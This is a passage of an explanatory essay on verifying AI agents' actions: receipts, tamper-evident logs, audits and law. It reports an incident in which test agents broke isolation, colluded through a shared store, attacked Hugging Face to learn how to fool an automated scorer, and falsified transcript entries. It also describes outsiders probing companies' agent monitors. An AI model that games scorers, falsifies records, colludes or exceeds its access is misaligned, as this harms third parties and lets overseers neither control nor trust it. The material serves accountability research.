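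- The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it. Otherwise, putting it on a public log would expose the owner's business.
- The receipt goes into a public transparency log with independent witnesses. With a private log, the owner would have to trust whoever ran it.
- The owner finds and reads the receipts herself, so she doesn't depend on a company in the middle to assemble them.

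Encryption poses a practical problem, because the payment company has never heard of the clinic and doesn't know which key to use. Sello puts the clinic's public encryption key inside the agent's authorisation token, the digital pass that the agent presents to each service. The token's issuer signs the whole token, so the agent can't substitute another key without breaking the signature. For a £60 refund, the steps are:

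1. The agent sends its request and token to the payment company.
2. The payment company checks the token's signature, then makes the refund or declines.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, a hash of the request and a hash of the reply.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the clinic's key and signs the result with its own.
5. It submits the receipt to a transparency log, which returns a proof of membership.
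6. Later, the clinic hashes its copy of the token to get a reference number and asks the logs for every receipt with that number.
7. For each one, the clinic checks that the right log returned it, verifies the proof and the payment company's signature, and decrypts it.

The receipts contain hashes of the requests, not the requests themselves. To learn exactly what a request contained, the clinic needs a copy from elsewhere, perhaps from the hosting firm. It can then check that copy against the hash.

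Figuera also handles stolen keys sensibly. A thief with the payment company's key could write any date on a forged receipt. Sello goes by the time the log added the receipt, which the thief can't backdate, and rejects receipts signed with that key if they were added after the company withdrew it. Forgeries logged before then would still pass.

Receipts take little computing power. On an ordinary laptop, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took about 0.28. A service handling 1,000 requests a second would use just under half of one processor core for receipts, and the clinic could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. Each receipt is 467 bytes. These tests used a mock log on the same machine, so they leave out the time needed to reach a real one. Figuera suggests submitting receipts in the background to avoid delaying the refund, though a crash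 could then leave an action without a receipt.

He compares Sello with seven similar projects and concludes that none of them has all four properties. His table credits only Sello with signing by the receiver. That seems too strict, since he also says that Signet lets the server that runs a tool sign its responses with its own key. Sello's combination of the four properties may still be new.

No service had adopted Sello when the paper appeared in May 2026. The project offers software that lets services written in Python issue receipts, but Figuera admits that services had no reason to adopt Sello. His most promising suggestion is to pay a service only if it issues a receipt. Browsers create a roughly similar incentive by rejecting certificates that haven't been logged. The payment rule wouldn't settle who pays for the logs.

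Sello was also built for owners. It protects the clinic against the hosting firm, but the patient can't read the receipts unless the clinic shows them to her. Figuera proposes also encrypting each receipt to a regulator, which would help her more, but he hasn't built this. Encrypted receipts still reveal some information to the public, such as which service signed them.

### Agent Flight Recorder

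In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (September 2026) try to make the operator's record as hard to rewrite as possible. Their system records eight things about each action: what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved it, what ran, what changed, what information the agent had used, which versions of the code were running, and which other agent had asked for the action. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

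The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and gathers every 100 or so into a Merkle tree. It then chains the trees together. If M(t) is the root of batch t, the system computes

R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. It publishes R(t) on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain, so the operator can't take it back. The entries stay with the operator in encrypted form. Each has its own key, which lets an operator show an auditor three entries out of a thousand without opening the rest.

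Bindschaedler and colleagues added these layers one at a time and attacked the log at ten positions with each version.

| Attack | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

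The 90% reflects the weakness in the toy chain above. One of the ten positions was the last entry, and no later entry could reveal a change to it. The trees close that gap if the checker has the hashes of every entry in the batch, which the recorder has already fixed. An operator with two complete versions of the log is caught only when one of them conflicts with a published root.

The full system added a median of 48 microseconds per action, too little for anyone to notice, and used 512 bytes. Publishing the roots for 100,000 actions would cost about $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on Ethereum, but $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both figures assume particular fees and currency prices. At one action a second, batches of 100 give the operator about 100 seconds to change an entry before the batch's root becomes public. Batches of ten would cut that to 10 seconds but raise the $2.30 cost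 to about $23.

Nearly all of the tests used artificial activity, with 38 real actions used to check the speed. The perfect detection scores mostly confirm that the cryptography works as it should, so they are less impressive than they look. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness was not a goal. An action that bypasses the recorder will be missing from the public record, even if nobody has tampered with it.

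### Intact records with something missing

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference with an invented law-office case. A firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the company. The agent's March log is signed and chained, and it passes every check. The log lists three such emails, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account.

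Zhao proves that no amount of signing could have closed this gap. Imagine two possible histories. In the first, the agent sent three approved emails. In the second, it sent the same three and a fourth that nobody approved, and left the fourth out of its log. Call the log R₁ in the first history and R₂ in the second. The logs are identical, so any rule V for judging the claim must give the same answer:

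R₁ = R₂, so V(R₁) = V(R₂)

Answering "true" would be wrong in the second history and answering "false" would be wrong in the first, so a reliable rule can only return "unknown." The signatures and hashes are part of R, so they are the same in both histories and can't distinguish them. The proof assumes that the operator may leave actions out but never invents any. This strengthens the result, because even such an operator can't prove its own log complete.

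Receipts from outside services only partly solve the problem. If the agent uses a service that doesn't issue receipts, or does something on the hosting firm's own machine, the log will have no record of it, and the clinic can't tell whether the agent did anything. Figuera suggests that certain services could send a regular signal during each session, so that a missing signal would be suspicious. But the operator might be able to block the signals, a problem Figuera leaves unsolved.

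A log may also fail to return receipts that it holds. If the clinic asks for everything under its reference number, it might get only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass their checks. The omission may be accidental, for example because the log lacks an index for that kind of search or because the other ten are in a different log. Certificate Transparency has the same problem. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of systems based on such logs, monitors can't guarantee that they have fetched a complete set of certificates.

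Services can collude with the operator too. A payment company could sign a receipt for a refund that never happened, or sign an old receipt again to make one refund look like two. Sello treats receipts as duplicates if their details match to the second, so it misses repeats with a different timestamp. A better defence is to compare records across organisations, since a real refund usually involves several. If the payment company has a receipt but the patient's bank has no record of the money, something is wrong.

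Finally, an entry may be false when it is first written. Dai and colleagues built a case in which a small program changed a failed software test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the record. The model then treated the false result as real, and a log of everything sent to the model contained the same error. A separate record of what the computer had run revealed the change because it showed that the test program had ended with an error code. Checking that record caught all 11 falsified results and raised no false alarms in 14 runs without falsification. The record could show that the test had failed, but not what the full result had been.

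### Finding what is missing

One way to stop a log from withholding entries is to require proof that each answer is complete. The log keeps an index sorted by reference number and commits to it with a Merkle tree. Suppose the clinic's number is 5502. The log returns the entries at positions 41 and 42, both numbered 5502, and shows that position 40 holds 5490 and position 43 holds 5519. Since the positions are consecutive and the index is sorted, it can't contain a third entry numbered 5502. *A BUD You Can Count On* (2026), which concerns records on blockchains, uses neighbouring entries in this way to prove that a given entry doesn't exist.

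Someone still has to check that the index contains everything in the log. These authenticated queries can also be slow. *Cryptographic Verifiability for Voter Registration Systems* (2025) describes a prototype built with the log library Trillian and mentions that Trillian dropped support for this kind of index in 2021 because of performance problems.

Sending each receipt to several logs is easier to arrange. A receipt then stays hidden only if all the log operators hide it. The clinic has to query every log, and the logs have to be independent in practice, so one company can't run them all.

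The clinic can also download the whole log and search it at home. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes doing this for a service that publishes people's encryption keys. A single command reads every entry and picks out those for one email address, so a user can see whether the service has ever handed out a false key in her name. The service could have hidden a false key by showing users a copy of the log from before that key was added, so Valsorda corrected the program to check how recently the witnesses signed the copy.

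A log of 1,048,576 Sello receipts would take up about 490 megabytes, which a laptop can search quickly. A log with a billion new receipts a day would grow by 467 gigabytes daily, too much for an owner such as a dental clinic to download. Most owners would have to pay a monitoring service, and they couldn't be sure it was reading everything. Dahlberg and Pulls (2017), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, designed a way for customers to check that a monitor's notices were correct. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) proposed that monitors sign a receipt for each certificate they see, so that a monitor that ignored a forgery couldn't later deny having seen it.

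All three methods can recover only receipts that somebody logged. To find unlogged actions, the checker has to compare the operator's record with the records of the services that received them, as with the hosting firm's 209 refunds and the payment company's 212. Financial auditors do much the same when they write to a company's bank to confirm a balance.

Zhao recommends comparing records in both directions. Checking the payment company's records against the hosting firm's reveals omissions. The reverse check reveals inventions, such as the £60 refund that the firm wrote into entry 2, for which the payment company would have no matching payment. A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish who was at fault. In Zhao's law-office case, for example, a person might have sent the fourth email from the agent's account.

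Dai and colleagues tested two-way comparison with their own outside record as the second source. They fixed the rules in advance, ran three agent programs with a model they hadn't used before, and altered 66 of the resulting records. The comparison caught 64 of them and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones. On an earlier set, it had caught 109 of 115 altered records, but with the exceptions fixed beforehand it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean ones, most of them for the same harmless reason.

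Whoever ran the test machine controlled that outside record, and in the clinic's case this would be the hosting firm. But the company that supplied the model had kept its own copy of each exchange. Dai and colleagues retrieved all 708 copies, and every one matched their record exactly. A useful receiver's record may therefore already exist for many agents, if the model company still has it and is willing to produce it.

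Comparing everything can be expensive, so a checker may prefer a sample. Suppose a regulator gets access to the payment company's records and picks each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, then looks for it in the hosting firm's log. If the firm left out *k* actions, the chance of finding at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 5% sample and 20 omitted actions, that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

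| Actions omitted | 1% sample | 5% sample | 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The regulator has to draw the sample from the receiver's records. If she drew it from the hosting firm's log, she could never find an omission, however large the sample, because the log doesn't contain the omitted actions. The firm also must not know the sample in advance, or it could add the missing entries before she checks the log.

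Checking a 5% sample is an easy way to find out whether the firm habitually leaves out actions. It would probably miss a single omission, such as the refusal of one patient's refund. But the patient received the refusal email herself, so if the hosting firm's log has no entry for it, that email is enough to show that the log is incomplete.

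## Who may look, and on whose terms

Comparing the hosting firm's log with the payment company's records requires access to both. A regulator may be able to demand them, but a researcher usually has to ask the company she wants to check, which then has a say in how she checks it.

The independence that companies like to claim for such a checker has at least five parts. Suppose the hosting firm invites a consultancy to look into complaints about refunds.

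- Who selects the checker? The firm could pick a consultancy that has never embarrassed a client.
- Who pays? A consultancy that needs the firm's next contract has a reason to be gentle.
- Who controls the evidence? If the firm's staff extract the records, the consultancy sees what they chose to extract.
- Who sets the scope? The firm could ask about refunds in April, when the patient's complaint is about March.
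- Who decides on publication? A damning report does the patient no good in the firm's drawer.

A consultancy could refuse any fee and still be allowed to see only April.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed public example comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 it was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

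Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI then brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. Their 91-page report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. Two METR employees and a Redwood employee on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned a single two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July, but OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August.

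The two sides agreed on a period, 26 June to 13 July, though almost everything the team read dated from 7 July or later. They also agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
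7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The team had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. It also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could ask for more data, and several times it received some.

Roughly 1,200 agents used the board in the period under investigation, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents thought the scorer might read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include such a check. Early press accounts, including The Decoder's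 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. In fact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves within hours of setting up the board.

Hugging Face could hardly have discovered this alone. It counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reported, but a server's records don't contain an intruder's reasons. Those were in the transcripts, which only OpenAI had.

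### Evidence that the agents had altered

The agents' interest in the scorer also made them interested in falsifying their transcripts. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its set had clearly considered some kind of tampering. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had made an entry show something other than what the machine did. A hash chain can't catch such entries because they were false when they were recorded.

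The successful cases were all small and obvious tests. The team looked for subtler ones and found none, although it admits that good falsification would be hard to spot. It reasonably argues that agents able to erase their traces completely would probably have left half-successful attempts behind, and it found none. When the agents mentioned a target for the deception in their reasoning, it was the automated scorer, not the humans at OpenAI.

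To find out how much was missing, the team picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From this it estimated that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. But many transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' working environments had sometimes reset, so the set contained only a bit over 90% of what those agents had done on the board.

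This is the same kind of check as looking up a sample of the payment company's refunds in the hosting firm's log, but it was weaker because both records came from OpenAI. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the board, and OpenAI made its copy on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed anything important, but can't rule it out.

Three people couldn't have read all the material, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to finish 1,300 of them. The team therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked what they could by hand.

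That assistant was an awkward choice because instances of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. The team caught the model making ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team found no instance of the model lying, but says they might have missed it.

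### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI itself chose METR to do the checking. On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR had published a demanding list of what such an investigation should cover, so it wasn't a lenient choice. But no outside body could have insisted on a second team.

Money seems to have mattered least. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate. That is less than 1% of the around $71 million that METR's *Updates* mentions in commitments from funders over six months. METR depends on the companies much more for access than for money, and it can't buy that access elsewhere.

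OpenAI controlled the evidence throughout. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team pointed out in a draft that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. The extra transcripts let the team correct at least one misreading. It had taken "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, for a stage of some joint project until it learned on the third visit that this was an agent's name.

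The team couldn't run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the team couldn't test how the model behaved in a similar situation.

The narrow scope excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May and their compromise of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. It also excluded whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

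The last exclusion is particularly important because OpenAI reported on its own response. According to Forlini, its 37-page report acknowledged that the company didn't learn of the breach for a week and that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. The report also listed improvements to OpenAI's monitoring. METR and Redwood didn't see it before publication, and checking it wasn't part of their job. So although the public has an outside account of what the agents did, it has to rely on OpenAI's account of how the company failed to notice.

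OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. In return, the team could tell readers whether the cuts mattered. On the first page, the team states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The noted cuts include some background on how the research model was trained and used. The team's private report had quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public report, so the team paraphrased others.

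Critics said that these terms prevented real independence. Some thought that the team was far too small and that the excluded questions were the most important ones, especially how agents came to control OpenAI's own systems. Others objected to using an implicated model as an analyst. The most serious objection was that METR has a reason not to upset OpenAI, whatever the contract says, because OpenAI can decline to invite it next time. One critic wanted the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US air crashes.

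METR had partly conceded the point about leverage in a footnote. While drafting and negotiating the cuts, the team knew that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and this affected some of its judgement calls. It still stands by its substantive claims. It also credits OpenAI with answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked, and calls the exercise an "excellent precedent".

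The critics seem right about scope and leverage. Their case against the findings is weaker, because the findings are detailed and unflattering to OpenAI, and they come with an unusually full list of reasons for doubt. Readers can rely fairly heavily on the report for what the agents did that week, but it is hardly evidence of OpenAI's conduct.

Everything also depended on OpenAI's willingness. Platformer noted that no rule had required the company to make this level of detail public. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argued that the public knew about the recent hacking failures only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. That slightly overstates this case, because Hugging Face noticed and announced the break-in first, though Hugging Face couldn't have explained why the agents did it. Common Dreams reported that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI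 have called for a federal agency to investigate AI companies. Such an agency could remove the company's control over who investigates and what the investigation covers.

### From approval to redaction

METR's terms with companies have changed a good deal in a year. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether a malicious person could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to do dangerous things. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI's guidelines determined which were in scope, and a non-disclosure agreement required METR to submit its public post to OpenAI for approval.

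METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested models the companies were using internally and reviewed non-public information about how the companies controlled them. It asked whether an agent inside an AI company could start a "rogue deployment", roughly one that runs without the company's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not to make them hard to shut down. According to The Decoder, the report also documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions.

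METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. This is better than letting companies approve the whole text, because they can withhold facts but can't soften the conclusions. Covering four companies at once may also have helped, since people would have noticed if one dropped out.

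METR does publish negative verdicts under such arrangements. In the same month, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

In July, METR said that investigators need to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or recreate the situation, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest investigations, they would also need someone to retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The team at OpenAI got transcripts and interviews. It could run the model behind 5% of the attackers but not the one behind the other 95%,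 and the investigation excluded the role of training.

### Evaluators inside the building

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require certain redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

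Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. It compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work on a bank's premises. The comparison only partly fits, because bank examiners are there by law and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

A first result suggests a conflict between deep access and publication. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR had the right to disclose this and did so in the opening paragraph. A later table lists the important evidence it could and couldn't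 discuss.

Readers of that assessment are mostly trusting METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, since METR doesn't sell Anthropic's models, but sceptics can't repeat the test as they could with open source. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. With four groups, another evaluator is more likely to notice what one misses, provided their scopes overlap.

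| Arrangement | What the outsiders saw or can see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, 2025 | The methods and results of one set of experiments | What OpenAI approved |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence at four companies | Their own conclusions, with the non-public evidence that each company cleared |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | One message board, about 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers | Their findings, after OpenAI's redactions, and whether those mattered |
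| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Their own reports, after any redactions, and whether those mattered |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Whatever each agreement covers | Their own findings, possibly redacted or delayed |

The companies chose the outsiders in every row. METR appears in all five, which brings experience and allows comparisons between companies, but also means relying heavily on one organisation's judgement and reputation. Not everyone accepts that reputation, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Outside experts have also set conditions for placing evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic, in a letter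 backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and described in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

This kind of access lets outsiders test a company's safeguards directly, which they can't do with a transcript. METR lists two exercises, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, in which one or two outsiders spent three weeks trying to get past the company's internal system for monitoring its agents. They found several new weaknesses at each company. The exercises partly address the question about safeguards that was out of scope in August, though testing the October system doesn't show how the July one failed.

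### Levels of assurance

"Third-party assessment" can mean two days with selected files or a year with the access an employee has. METR has said in the past that it didn't claim to have audited anybody or to provide meaningful oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much to trust an assessment. The lowest involves an audit of particular systems over a limited time. At the highest, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

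The August investigation was nearer the bottom of that scale, because it was short and OpenAI itself vouched for the completeness of what it handed over. The team's random sample of messages raised it somewhat by testing one of the company's datasets against another. Even an evaluator with staff access relies on what the company's own computers display, so getting near the top would take evidence that the company doesn't control, such as receipts from the services its agents contacted, or hardware attestation.

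A lower level on the scale is sometimes better value. For the clinic's refunds, an auditor could probably learn most of what matters in a day by comparing a random sample of the payment company's records with the hosting firm's log. With a scale like this, the hosting firm couldn't advertise that day's work as a full audit.

### What the law requires

So far, outsiders have checked AI agents only at the companies' invitation. A law can change that in three ways, which public debate often confuses. It can require companies to let someone audit them. It can license auditors, which settles who is qualified to do the checking but may leave companies free not to hire one. Or it can require companies to report incidents to the authorities, though nobody necessarily checks those reports.

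| Kind of rule | Example | What it involves | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to be audited | Illinois, SB 315 | An independent audit every year from 2028 | Large frontier developers |
| Licence for auditors | California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Private bodies, approved by the state, certify AI systems | Developers that volunteer |
| Duty to report incidents | California, SB 53 | A report within 15 days | Frontier developers |
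| Duty to report incidents | New York, RAISE Act | A report within 72 hours | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Voluntary promise | White House Accord | Companies work with outside auditors or evaluators | Companies that signed |

Illinois went furthest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's law, signed in July, as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the big companies that build the most capable models. These developers will no longer be able to avoid an audit by not inviting an auditor. The audits' value will depend on the other parts of independence, above all on what the auditor may see and whether the public learns the result.

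California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and protects whistleblowers. Developers must say how they use outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

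The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. SB 53 covers, roughly, death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The false tip to the Philadelphia police falls well short of that, and the Medicare breach very probably does too. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the deception clause covers the Hugging Face attack.

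Reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public gets an anonymised summary once a year. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. This reporting helps the state spot patterns, but Services Australia and the police in Philadelphia wouldn't have learned from it that an AI agent had been on their websites.

Anthropic says the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. A public deadline makes it embarrassing to do nothing, but the commitment is voluntary, and each company can still pick an auditor it likes.

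### Licensed checkers

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a private body that the state licenses or designates to check AI systems against stated requirements. The idea is that a government department can't hire enough specialists to examine every system, but can examine the bodies that do. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in 2025, with a different name for these bodies. Under the bill, the attorney general would designate them after reviewing their plans for keeping risks acceptable. A developer whose system had a certificate could use it as a defence if sued over an injury or property damage.

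An IVO would be more independent than an invited evaluator in some respects. The state, rather than the company, would decide who qualified, and it could withdraw the designation from a body that certified anything submitted to it. The company could still choose among the qualified bodies, and how those bodies earn their money affects how strict they can be. The law or the licence would have to settle other questions, including whether an IVO may demand raw records and whether it must publish a refusal.

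The legal defence is the most disputable part. It gives companies a good reason to volunteer, which a licence alone doesn't. But it also weakens the claims of people who suffer harm, because of a check done before the harm happened. Their lawyers would still need the record of the run in question, and a strong defence makes it less likely that a case gets far enough for a court to order the company to produce it.

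### The clinic's hosting firm

Hardly any of these rules and agreements apply to the companies that run most agents. The hosting firm didn't build a frontier model and has far less than $500 million in revenue, so it has no duties under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law. It signed no agreement at the White House, and METR won't send six people to examine it. The EU's logging duties probably won't cover a booking agent either when they take effect. The company that trained the underlying model may face an audit in Illinois, but an auditor looking for catastrophic risks has no reason to ask about a £60 refund.

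Of these approaches, only the IVO could easily be extended to ordinary operators. As introduced, SB 813 covered AI applications as well as the models inside them, and one body could specialise in booking and payment agents, just as inspection bodies already specialise in lifts or boilers. A licensed body might check a hosting firm once for all the clinics that use it, though the firm would still decide whether to apply.

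The patient has some older rights, depending on where she lives. In Britain she can ask the clinic for the personal data it holds about her, and the clinic normally has to answer within a month. That data could well include her emails and the log entries about her cancellation, but probably not the agent's general instructions, and she couldn't tell whether the log was complete. If she sued, a court could order the clinic or the hosting firm to disclose more, but few people go to court over £60.

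The clinic is better placed because it can negotiate before it signs. It could insist on choosing the auditor, giving the auditor the raw records and the payment company's list of refunds, and letting the auditor look at any month. It could also reserve the right to show patients whatever concerns them. A single dental clinic may not get all of that from a large hosting firm, but a few hundred clinics buying together might.

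## Whether verification is a public good, and who should pay

If a few hundred clinics hired an auditor together, each would pay only a small share of the bill. But if they published the report, clinics that had refused to join could read it too, and so could every patient. Each clinic would therefore have some reason to let the others pay.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and the provider can't easily keep out people who haven't paid. A lighthouse is the textbook example. A subscription website meets only the first condition, which makes it a club good. A haircut meets neither and is a private service.

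Verification involves several different things, and they don't all pass.

| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the provider keep out non-payers? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and checking tools | No | Only if it sells them instead of releasing them openly | Public if open, otherwise for paying members |
| Shared logs | Reading hardly does; adding entries takes up space | Yes, though a log that outsiders can't read loses its purpose | Public for readers, a members' service for those who add entries |
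| Access to evidence | Yes | Yes | Private service |
| Published findings | No | Hardly | Public |

An open-source proof checker works equally well no matter how many people download it. Trestman treats both the design and the operation of watchbots as public goods. That seems right only for the design, because running a watchbot uses computing power that somebody has to buy.

There are limits to how widely access to evidence can be shared. Copying a transcript costs almost nothing, but every extra reader could leak a patient's bank details, and an engineer who is answering one evaluator's questions can't answer another's at the same time. Findings become public only if someone publishes them, and a report that a consultancy gives only to its client can stay private forever. Finding out why the patient didn't get her £60 is worth a good deal to her, but little to anyone else unless the cause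 affects them too.

### Ten users and a $100,000 check

The argument for paying collectively has four steps:

1. Published findings benefit many people besides whoever paid for them.
2. It is hard to stop non-payers from using the findings.
3. Markets therefore supply too few checks.
4. Collective funding would do better.

Suppose a thorough check of the hosting firm's agent costs $100,000, and ten dental chains that use it would each value the published findings at $20,000. The findings are worth $200,000 in all, so the check is well worth doing. But no chain will buy it alone, since it would pay $100,000 for something worth $20,000 to it. The chains could split the bill, with these results if some of them hold back:

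| Chains that pay | Cost to each | Gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10,000 | $10,000 | No non-payers |
| 9 | $11,111 | $8,889 | $20,000 |
| 6 | $16,667 | $3,333 | $20,000 |
| 5 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| 4 | $25,000 | A loss of $5,000 | $20,000, if the four went ahead |

A chain that expects the other nine to pay does better by staying out. If six of the ten reason this way, the remaining four would lose money by going ahead, so nobody gets the findings.

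Ten chains could probably solve this with a contract under which nobody pays unless all ten sign. A chain that refused would give up a gain of $10,000, so it would normally sign unless it thought it could bargain for a smaller share of the cost. This is much harder with a large group. If 10,000 patients each valued the findings at $20, the total would again be $200,000, but organising them might cost more per patient than the $10 each would have to contribute.

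The third step also fails if one party values the check enough to pay for it alone. An insurer that stood to save $120,000 would do so, as would the hosting firm if a good report brought in more than $100,000 of new business. This is one reason companies so often pay for their own audits.

The fourth step needs separate support. A fund that made each of the ten chains pay $10,000 would improve on the market if the findings were worth $20,000 to each chain. If they were worth only $5,000 to each, the fund would have spent $100,000 on something worth $50,000. Chains that expect a bill have no reason to be honest about what a check is worth to them, so whoever runs the fund has to guess.

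### Failure records as infrastructure

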